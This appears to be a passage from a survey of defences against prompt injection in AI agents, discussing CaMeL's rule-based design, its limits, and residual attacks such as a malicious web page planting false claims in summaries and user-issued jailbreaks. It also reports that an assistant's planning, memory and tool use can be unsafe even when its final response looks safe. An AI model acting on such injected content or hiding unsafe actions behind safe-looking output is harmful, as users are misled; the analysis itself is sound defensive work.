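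The guarantee also depends on the software that enforces the rules and on the rules themselves, since a missing rule gives no protection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and that features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. But checking each action does address a weakness of filters on final responses. Mia and colleagues found that an assistant's planning, memory and use of tools could be unsafe even when a filter had made its final response safe.

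Even with perfect rules, a malicious web page can put false claims into a summary that the user then believes, because the summary is only text and triggers no protected action. These designs also offer little protection against jailbreaks, where the harmful request comes from the user, whose instructions the system is built to trust.
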